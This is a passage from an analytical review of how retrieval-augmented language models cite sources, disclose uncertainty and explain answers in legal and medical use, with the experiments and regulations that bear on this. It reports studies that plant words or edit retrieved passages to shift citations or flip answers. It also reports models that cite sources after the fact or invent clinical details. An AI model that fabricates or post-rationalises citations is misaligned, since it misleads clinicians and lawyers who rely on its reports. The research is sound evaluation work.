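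Counted this way, the model cited the doctored passage in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% of control cases on all four question sets. On Natural Questions, for instance, it cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them, so the attributable rate was −15.9 percentage points. A rate that starts at 100% can only fall, and any edit that disturbs the answer will lower it a little, so the negative result doesn't mean that planting made the citations more faithful. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from, the control rate fell to almost zero and the attributable rate rose to between 10.6 and 19.7 points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate, and it gave the lowest figure.

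Wallat and colleagues set out to count citations for the same phrase, so the 55% they reported for their own version of this variant isn't simply the same mistake. Keeping only the answers in which the phrase reappeared is harder to defend. The Qwen model repeated the four words in 60% to 74% of its answers even when nothing was planted, because it had written them in the first place.

### What a moved citation means

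Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the question sets drawn from Wikipedia. That conclusion is stronger than their test supports, because the test measures how often four pasted words can move a citation. If a model answered everything from memory and then carefully picked the passage that best supported each sentence, the pasted words would never move its citations. It would score zero on the test even though all its citations were post-rationalised. Another model might take its answer from passage 1 but choose the citation number by matching words. It would do badly on the test even though its original citation was faithful.

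Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation may also have a more innocent explanation. Their prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and after planting, the doctored passage does contain the words of the answer. By citing it, the model could be following the prompt, if imperfectly. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to start a citation. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, this tendency depended heavily on whether the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", had less effect than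 they expected. They suggest that the decision to cite may run in parallel with producing the answer, which would explain why stray words can affect a citation so easily. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so this remains a hypothesis about one small model.

Neither planting study used legal or medical questions. Khan and Bhuyan's models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Command R+, though large, dates from 2024. The rates are therefore not a reliable guide to current legal or medical products, especially since the same small model's rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% depending on the questions.

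### Training on correct answers

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train some models to search for documents. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards the model when they match. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such models, all trained from the same Qwen model, and found that they were no better than the original at relying on their sources and citing them properly. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, were statistically indistinguishable from the original. The third, R-Search, had slightly higher rates on all four question sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 percentage points.

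The study could only detect changes of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. The researchers also gave the models fixed passages, whereas in training the models had searched for passages themselves. Still, the result makes sense, because a wrong citation doesn't lower the reward if the reward depends only on the answer.

In medicine, this kind of training can make citations less reliable. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A second version, which got no credit for a correct answer unless the cited passages supported every claim, reduced that share to 4.7% with accuracy at 75.1%.

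These percentages measure support. To test whether the retrieved passages also influenced the answers, Chen and colleagues replaced them with passages for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by only 5.2 points in the model rewarded for answers alone, so it had evidently been getting most of its answers from memory. It fell by 16.6 points in the model also rewarded for support. Chen and colleagues say that their method can enforce only support, yet it seems to have increased the model's use of its sources as well. The drawback was that the better-grounded model did worse when retrieval failed, with 58.5% accuracy on the irrelevant passages, compared with 69.4% for the other model.

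### Swapping the evidence

The Hallucination Dependence Index applies a similar idea to clinical summaries. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, give a model two prompts that are identical except for the evidence. One contains the evidence about a patient's case, and in the other the researchers replace it so that the model has nothing to base its answer on. The index is the fraction of the model's hallucination that the evidence removes. If $h_0$ is the rate of hallucination without the evidence and $h_1$ the rate with it, the definition amounts to

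$$\text{HDI} = \frac{h_0 - h_1}{h_0}$$

An index value near 1 means the evidence removes nearly all the hallucination, and a value near 0 means it makes hardly any difference. The usual measure, the share of claims that the evidence supports, can't distinguish a model that reads the evidence from one that is likely to write plausible claims about similar patients because of its training. On 119 lung cancer cases, the evidence supported between 81.9% and 93.2% of the claims made by each of four models, but their index values ranged from 0.336 to 0.984.

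A low score can have two causes. A model may repeat much the same content whatever evidence it gets, which is dangerous, or it may decline to answer without evidence, which leaves little hallucination to remove. Gonehal and colleagues distinguish these by measuring how much content recurs between answers given with and without evidence. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini had a low score but an overlap of only 3.2%, so they attribute its score to sensible refusals.

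They also report that the index reverses the safety ranking based on supported claims. With the evidence, Google's gemini-2.5-flash had 93.2% of its claims supported, against 81.9% for a preview of gemini-3-flash. Without it, gemini-3-flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and gemini-2.5-flash in 64.8%. On those figures gemini-3-flash did worse in both conditions, so it is hard to see why anyone should call it safer. The index is a ratio, so a model can get a high score by doing very badly without evidence. A model that went from 90% hallucination without evidence to 18% with it would score 0.8, while one that went from 10% to 5% would score 0.5 despite being better in both conditions. The index helps show whether a model depends on its evidence, but it is a poor guide to which model a hospital should buy.

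Replacing all the evidence also can't show which document influenced which sentence. A finer test changes one statement in one document. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions from American medical licensing exams and edited a passage so that it supported a wrong option. They looked only at questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong option 21.4% of the time when instructed to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, and 9.8% when instructed to prefer its own knowledge of well-known facts.

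So on most of these questions, the altered passage did not lead GPT-5.6 to adopt the wrong answer. If a product cited that passage in GPT-5.6's answers, there would be reason to doubt that the passage had much influence on them. The test does not prove that the passage had little influence, because the other retrieved passages stayed in the prompt and could have supplied the answer, and because the answers in this test carried no citations.

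GPT-5.6 mostly ignored the false passage, which is good for the patient. A source should influence an answer only if the source is right, and models can be too compliant. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested nine leading models on clinical trial reports in which the treatment had been replaced with a different, sometimes nonsensical, one. It found that the models neither questioned the premise nor refused to answer. Their parametric knowledge became active when the nonsensical treatment first appeared, but the rest of the text then overrode it.

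### Does the reader need to know?

One could object that if a reader opens the source and finds that it supports the answer, it shouldn't matter whether the model used it. Lawyers often know a rule before they look up the authority for it, and few would call their briefs dishonest for that. The judge can still use the citation to check the rule. On this view, Wallat and colleagues are asking how the model reached its answer, when the reader only needs a justification for it.

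When a reader has checked a single answer against its source, it seems not to matter whether the model used that source. For example, a lawyer who has read the section of a statute that sets a 30-day deadline, and confirmed that it is in force, can rely on the deadline even if the model never used that section.

Whether the model used the source it cites affects what the reader can expect from its next answer. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 200 questions about its own prescribing protocol, and every answer is right and supported by its citation. Because the protocol follows common practice, the model could have answered all 200 from what it learned in training. The hospital then lowers its dose limit for patients with kidney disease. If the model was answering from memory, it may now give the old limit and cite the new protocol, just as it might cite *Dobbs* for an outdated abortion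 test. The trial could not have exposed this problem, because the protocol and the model's memory agreed on every question. The hospital could have checked whether the model was using the protocol by changing a few doses in a test copy and asking again.

How the model produced an answer also matters to whoever has to fix a wrong one, since better documents won't help much if the model isn't using them. Knowing this can show which sentences in an answer need checking. Chen and colleagues describe a question about a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. Their model, trained on correct answers alone, retrieved an American guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then added from memory that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The real figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

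Many readers don't open the source and treat the citation as a sign that the answer is reliable. How good a sign it is depends partly on how much the model needed its sources. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports an expert evaluation of medical answers in which 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements were factual when they cited a relevant passage, and 95.2% when they cited an irrelevant one. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. GPT-4o was apparently right most of the time whatever it cited, so a relevant citation was only weak evidence that a particular statement was true.

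Post-rationalised citations are arguably sometimes better than faithful ones. If a model copies its answer from a document, the reader has only that document as evidence. If the model answers from memory and a document then agrees, the reader may have two sources, and Goldman's argument about independent experts suggests that two are better than one. This works for the capital of Germany, provided the document wasn't in the training data, but much less well when the retrieved documents disagree. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug helps, and the system retrieves five trials, of which one found a benefit and four found none. A model that would have answered "yes" from memory can cite only the favourable trial. The doctor who opens it will see that it supports the answer but learn nothing about the other four.

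## Transparency: what an answer discloses and whether readers judge it better

If an answer cites only the one favourable trial out of five, the doctor needs the system to disclose the other four. How transparent an answer is depends on who is reading it and why. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, describe transparency as helping the people concerned to form an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, where it fails, how it works and how to use its output. Publishing all of a model's parameters would disclose a lot, but it wouldn't help a hospital choosing a product, which wants error rates for patients like its own, or a doctor on the ward, who wants to know whether to trust one dose.

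*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for auditing language models, makes the same point by saying that transparency is always "for someone". A machine-learning engineer can read a list of token probabilities, but the list means nothing to a compliance officer who has to certify that a model doesn't invent medical claims.

### What there is to disclose

Suppose a lawyer asks a tool how long a client has to sue over a broken written contract in Ohio, and it answers six years. That is the current rule. Ohio shortened the period from eight years in June 2021. The tool could disclose information about four things along with its answer.

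| Object | What the tool might disclose | How it helps the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The section of the Ohio code, with the sentence that sets the period | The lawyer can read the rule and see whether it applies |
| Uncertainty | A warning that the period may differ for breaches before the change | The lawyer knows what to check first |
| The system | The model, the legal database and the date of its last update | The lawyer can see whether the tool could know about the 2021 change |
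| The evaluation | The error rate on questions of state law, and who measured it and how | The lawyer can decide how much checking the tool needs in general |

The date is easy to overlook. If the publisher last updated the database in March 2021, the tool could answer "eight years" and cite an old version of the correct section of the code, and the citation would look correct. There are two dates to disclose, the end of the model's training and the publisher's last update of the database, because the answer may draw on either.

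A company's claim of "97% accuracy" means little to readers unless the company discloses which questions the testers asked, who marked the answers and what counted as an error.

Lucas and colleagues divide the subject differently. What they call epistemic transparency concerns the model's signs of its own uncertainty, and factual transparency concerns tracing claims to retrieved documents. Process transparency concerns whether outsiders can examine the evaluation itself, including the biases of any language model used as a judge. They add "baseline grounding", which means having simple, repeatable measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer, to compare with the judge's scores. (This has nothing to do with whether an answer's sources support it.)

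Lucas and colleagues' division of transparency into kinds suits an auditor better than a lawyer. Baseline grounding is a way of checking an evaluation, and they accept that these measures don't provide the other kinds of transparency. The scheme also has no separate category for the model, the documents and their date, perhaps because an auditor using the tool chooses the model and the test data. Lucas and colleagues match each kind of transparency to a kind of user, and recommend factual and process transparency for experts in a field, such as a pharmacologist checking answers about drug interactions. Leaving out uncertainty seems odd, since the pharmacologist would surely like to know which answers the model gave with the least confidence.

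### Checkable answers and answers full of references

An answer is checkable if its reader can find out, in the time available, whether the sources support the key claims. Having many references doesn't ensure this. An answer about a blood thinner that gave one reference, with the section number and the relevant sentence quoted, would be much easier to check than one that ended with twelve references, two of them to guidelines of over a hundred pages. The reader needs to know which source is cited for each claim, which edition it is and where to look in it. The reader also needs access to the source, which a paywall may prevent.

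Extra references can hinder readers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a dermatology assistant that shows passages from guidelines and a textbook with each answer. Physicians judged that at least one passage supported the answer for 80.2% of questions, but that only 60.6% of the individual passages did. A doctor with time to open only one passage would often have picked one that did not support the answer.

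References also don't let a reader check for omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as a missing judgment. A lawyer can check the quotation against the record, but nothing in the answer shows that a judgment is missing, and Williams concludes that the only way to find it is to redo the research. That may be slightly too strong, because if the tool disclosed its search terms and everything the search returned, including the documents it didn't cite, the lawyer could at least catch omissions that happened after the search. With the same disclosure, the doctor in the example above would see all five trials. The lawyer would still not see a controlling case that the search never found.

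### Calibration

A tool can attach a confidence level to each answer. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Here are made-up results for 200 answers from one model:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

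The model is well calibrated when it is hesitant and overconfident when it is sure. A doctor who decided to check only the answers below 95% would expect about five errors among the hundred unchecked answers, and would actually get twenty. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the answers:

$$\frac{100}{200}\times 15+\frac{60}{200}\times 10+\frac{40}{200}\times 0=10.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

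Even well-calibrated confidence levels are useful only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model got 146 of the 200 answers right, or 73%. If it had put "73% confident" on every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but the doctor would not have known which answers to check. A single case can't show whether a model is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it marks 95% confident.

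Calibration can also be good on one part of a subject and bad on another. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found that they handled established contract principles and older cases with high confidence. They did badly on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, which left judges much less discretion to refuse to enforce a contract. The rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7%. The models were probably confident here because decades of text describe the old rule. Training can help, for instance with scoring rules that reward abstention over a bad guess, but it can't make a model abstain because of a change if the model has no sign that the change happened.

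### Semantic entropy

A model can state its confidence, as in "I am 90% sure", but it generates those words in the same way as the rest of the answer. Lucas and colleagues instead display the probability that the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it, $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$. They summarise an answer of $n$ tokens by the average logarithm, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$, and treat low values as a warning. But the average can also be low because the model could word the same fact in several ways. For example, "2.5 mg twice daily" and "one 2.5 mg tablet morning and evening" share the probability between them, though a pharmacist would dispense the same thing for both.

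Semantic entropy, a measure developed by researchers at Oxford, avoids this by comparing meanings. One example is the dose of the blood thinner apixaban for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily, but the American label halves it for patients who meet two of three conditions: being at least 80, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a serum creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets the first two, so the right dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.

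1. **Sample.** Someone asks the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. **Group.** A program, usually another language model, puts answers with the same meaning together. Suppose six answers say 5 mg twice daily, three say 2.5 mg twice daily and one says 5 mg once daily.
3. **Calculate.** The program treats the shares of the groups as probabilities and computes their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

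$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms.) Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with ten different meanings would score $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. A score of 0.90 is a good reason to look up the label, but it doesn't show which answer is right, and in this example the most common answer would double the patient's dose.

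If all ten answers had said 5 mg twice daily, the semantic entropy would have been zero. It only compares the model's answers with one another, so a model that is consistently wrong gets the same score as one that is consistently right. Like Goldman's disciple, the repeated answers add no independent evidence. Consistent errors seem especially likely for exceptions to a general rule, such as this one. High entropy doesn't always indicate an error either, because the question may be ambiguous or several doses may be acceptable. The measure is best at detecting guesses, and answers must also be checked against a source to detect mistakes the model has learned.

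### Two legal standards

American law makes transparency a condition for exempting some medical software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps with diagnosis and treatment. Since 2016, a statute has excluded software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January, sets out these criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The fourth criterion is that the maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendations to make a decision about a patient.

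According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by disclosing the software's intended use, its patient population, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. That seems sensible, since a doctor with two minutes to treat a stroke can't review much. Chatbots for patients and programs that analyse photographs of moles can't use this exemption, however good their references are.

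Software that fails the test isn't illegal, but it remains a device that the FDA can oversee. When software passes, the doctor's review in effect replaces some of the regulator's. The criterion concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, so a product could meet it even if few doctors ever opened a source. The safety of this arrangement is therefore limited by how well doctors can spot a bad recommendation when they do look at its basis.

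Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets a transparency standard for high-risk systems as a whole. Their operation must be transparent enough for deployers, meaning professional users such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. A system could meet all these requirements without citing a source for any particular answer.

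These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The amendments kept its core requirements but allowed more time for high-risk systems, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The start date for systems that the Act itself lists as high-risk moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Lewis Silkin gives these dates in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

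The high-risk list includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not tools that do the same for lawyers, so most legal research products will probably stay outside Article 13. They do come under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026 whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Its duties include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking generated content as artificial. These disclosures won't help the lawyer decide whether the period in Ohio is six years or eight.

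### Experiments on readers

Both standards assume that people who get more information will judge better. To test this, researchers must assess right and wrong answers separately. Williams describes the goal as appropriate reliance and measures it by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A disclosure that makes people accept more output, whether correct or not, improves the first rate and worsens the second.

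Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time, though they didn't tell participants this. Some replies included a paragraph of explanation, some three clickable sources, some both and some neither. Each participant saw each kind of reply twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

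| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first difference is negative because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones, so the useful comparison is between rows. Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as transparency is supposed to do. But adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of that reduction.

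Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave the answer yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so some of this gap may come from differences between the questions.

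The sources helped partly because, as Kim and colleagues found, they were real, relevant and generally accurate, even when attached to wrong answers. A participant who opened one could often discover the mistake, but 189 of the 308 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had listed sources, people who opened at least one gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Some of that difference may be because participants chose whether to click, and more careful ones may have been more likely to do so.

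#### Do irrelevant citations raise trust?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were the top Google results for the answer, and for others they were random links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five wasn't statistically significant.

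In a study by Ding and colleagues, relevant citations seem to have raised trust slightly, and random ones less, if at all. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, a citation added 0.394 points to trust, but trust fell by 0.268 if the citation was random, so a random citation was worth about 0.13 points more than none. Each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09. The regression also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

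Participants checked the citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and checking meant just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already doubted it. The experiment didn't record whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether citations improved anyone's judgement.

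#### Putting the evidence on the screen

People read more evidence when it takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 paid online participants eight claims each, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict and a certainty percentage, and participants could open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

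Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. That difference is much larger than in any condition of Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Participants in the later experiment could easily choose "do more research" when in doubt, whereas Kim's had to pick an answer. Everyone in the later experiment could also open the evidence, so there was no comparison group without it.

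The comparison of explanations is more reliable because Warren and colleagues assigned them at random. The two kinds of written explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they did affect how much people read. Of the group without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had one. People seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the evidence, with no measurable harm in this case.

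Certainty percentages can change how much people rely on a verdict even when they are uninformative. Warren and colleagues balanced their materials so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right, yet participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Showing confidence levels will help readers only if the levels track correctness, and readers usually cannot tell whether they do.

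#### Physicians

Chanda and colleagues tested physicians rather than paid online participants. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 dermatology questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

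When a physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. On average, then, physicians were fairly good at judging when to follow CORA. The pattern changes when the cases are split by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

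| Situation | Support seen | No support seen |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had to rate every passage, and CORA had highlighted the relevant sentences, so failure to read the sources can't explain the bottom row. They looked at the basis of the recommendation, as the FDA envisages in its criterion, and in 15 of 23 cases they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look grounded without containing the evidence needed to establish it. They add that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but an out-of-date guideline can support one.

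The estimate rests on very few cases, and the researchers didn't control which passages physicians found supportive. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement or harm came from the citations. Some physicians might also have corrected themselves just by thinking again. The choice of questions also favoured CORA, because Chanda and colleagues used only those for which the system rated its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the total.

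Showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study, but seems to have increased it in CORA when the sources looked supportive. The most likely reason is that Kim's sources often contradicted the wrong answers, whereas the passages in those 23 CORA cases appeared to agree with them. If so, showing sources mainly protects readers against answers that depart from their sources. It protects them much less when the system has found a plausible passage for a wrong answer, so a tool that gets better at matching passages to its answers could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

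#### Lawyers

There seems to be no comparable evidence for lawyers. Williams reports that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the errors are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Courts still rely on review. New York adopted a policy in 2026 with a model rule that judges can apply in their own courts. It requires anyone who uses AI for a filing to "carefully review" the result and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented material. Williams objects that courts are prescribing careful review without knowing how well it works.

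*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also includes a survey of 380 law students. Those who said they had come across fabricated citations also said they verified AI output more often. The bad experience may have made them more careful, but students who check more citations will also find more fabricated ones. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how many errors the students would catch.

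### When other people check the sources

Readers rarely clicking on sources is less worrying if someone else opens them. In the 2023 case in which ChatGPT had invented judicial opinions, the other side's lawyers exposed the problem when they couldn't find the opinions. A colleague, a judge's clerk or a researcher can also check an answer's sources if the answer shows them.

Auditors also have an advantage over individual readers because they can check a sample. Suppose 5% of a product's citations don't support their claims. A lawyer who opens one citation has a 5% chance of finding a bad one. An auditor who opens 50 chosen at random has a chance of $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, of finding at least one, and can estimate the error rate for everyone who uses the product. This is a reason to require citations even if most readers ignore them. Audits also give the company a reason to fix its citations,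 provided that auditors can get access. Some vendors have refused access to testers.

The argument works best for court filings, which go to an opponent who has good reason to look for mistakes. Advice to a client may never reach another lawyer, and a doctor may act on an answer within minutes. An audit that finds the mistake a month later will help future patients but not the one already treated. Auditors also face the same difficulty as the physicians who used CORA in recognising when a passage only appears to support an answer, although they can take longer and consult a specialist. A hospital could get some of the benefit by saving its staff's questions and the answers, and asking a pharmacist to check the sources for fifty answers each month.

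## Interpretability: whether the reasons behind an answer can be known

An audit can show whether a tool's citations support its answers, but not why the model gave those answers. Interpretability is the extent to which those reasons can be known, and disclosure doesn't guarantee it. Even if a developer published a language model's code, training text and all of its parameters, a lawyer would still not know why the model answered "six years" to a question about suing over a contract in Ohio, and in most cases neither would the developer.

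In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) notes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make a complicated model easier to follow. A secret model can also be simple. Rudin describes a model with three rules that uses only age and number of past crimes to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. If a company sold the model's predictions but hid the rules, the model would be interpretable but not transparent.

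### Plausible and faithful explanations

Language models readily produce explanations of their answers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. (Citation faithfulness applies the same idea to sources.)

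An explanation can predict a model's output well without being faithful to how the model produces it. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a second model built to imitate the first could make nearly the same predictions using a rule that people will be arrested because they are black. A judge who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly believe that the original model uses race.

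People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Kim, Warren and their colleagues measured how explanations affected readers' decisions, so their experiments can't show whether the explanations were faithful.

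Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, and want them to measure how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

A faithful explanation can also be factually wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems on 78 cases in which a patient asks how urgently to seek care. ChatGPT Health was the most accurate, choosing an acceptable level of urgency in 84.6% of cases, but 69.2% of its explanations contained clinical details that the patient hadn't given. A small language model judged the explanations under strict instructions and could flag reasonable inferences as well as inventions, so the rate of real fabrication is probably lower. In one clear fabrication, Mistral 7B told a man who had mentioned routine bloodwork, but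 no results, that his "elevated INR" (a measure of how slowly blood clots) suggested a clotting problem. If the invented result did influence the model's advice, the explanation was faithful, and a doctor could use it to see why the advice should be ignored.

### The argument for interpretable reasons

Many people think that high-stakes answers need interpretable reasons. Their argument has three premises:

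1. A professional who relies on an answer in a high-stakes case needs a justification for doing so.
2. The system's track record doesn't justify relying on this particular answer.
3. Knowing the reasons that produced the answer does.

The professional may not need to know the reasons, because something else might justify relying on the answer. A lawyer who has read the Ohio statute, for instance, doesn't need the model's reasons, but a doctor can't look up a cancer-risk score in the same way. The argument therefore matters most for answers that the user can't check or has no time to check.

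Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes the two main positions on when a clinician is justified in using a black box's output. The Explanation View requires that the clinician get an explanation of why the system produced the output. On the Validation View, the system only needs to have passed the kind of tests that medicine uses for drugs and devices. The two views conflict over systems that have passed such tests but provide no explanation of their outputs.

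Almost everyone agrees that relying on an answer needs some justification. *Trust in AI* (2022) gives the example of heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to trust the device. Their experience justifies that trust without their needing to know anything about the circuits. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a stricter view, which separates believing an algorithm's output from treating it as sufficient reason to act. On this view, the output of even a reliable black box should rarely be sufficient reason for a diagnosis or a prescription. A doctor could accept both positions by believing a risk score but still wanting a biopsy before operating.

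#### Can a track record justify one answer?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors are justified in using these drugs because trials and experience show that they work. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct the argument as an analogy in which randomised trials can establish that an opaque machine-learning system is reliable, just as they can for a drug whose mechanism is unknown.

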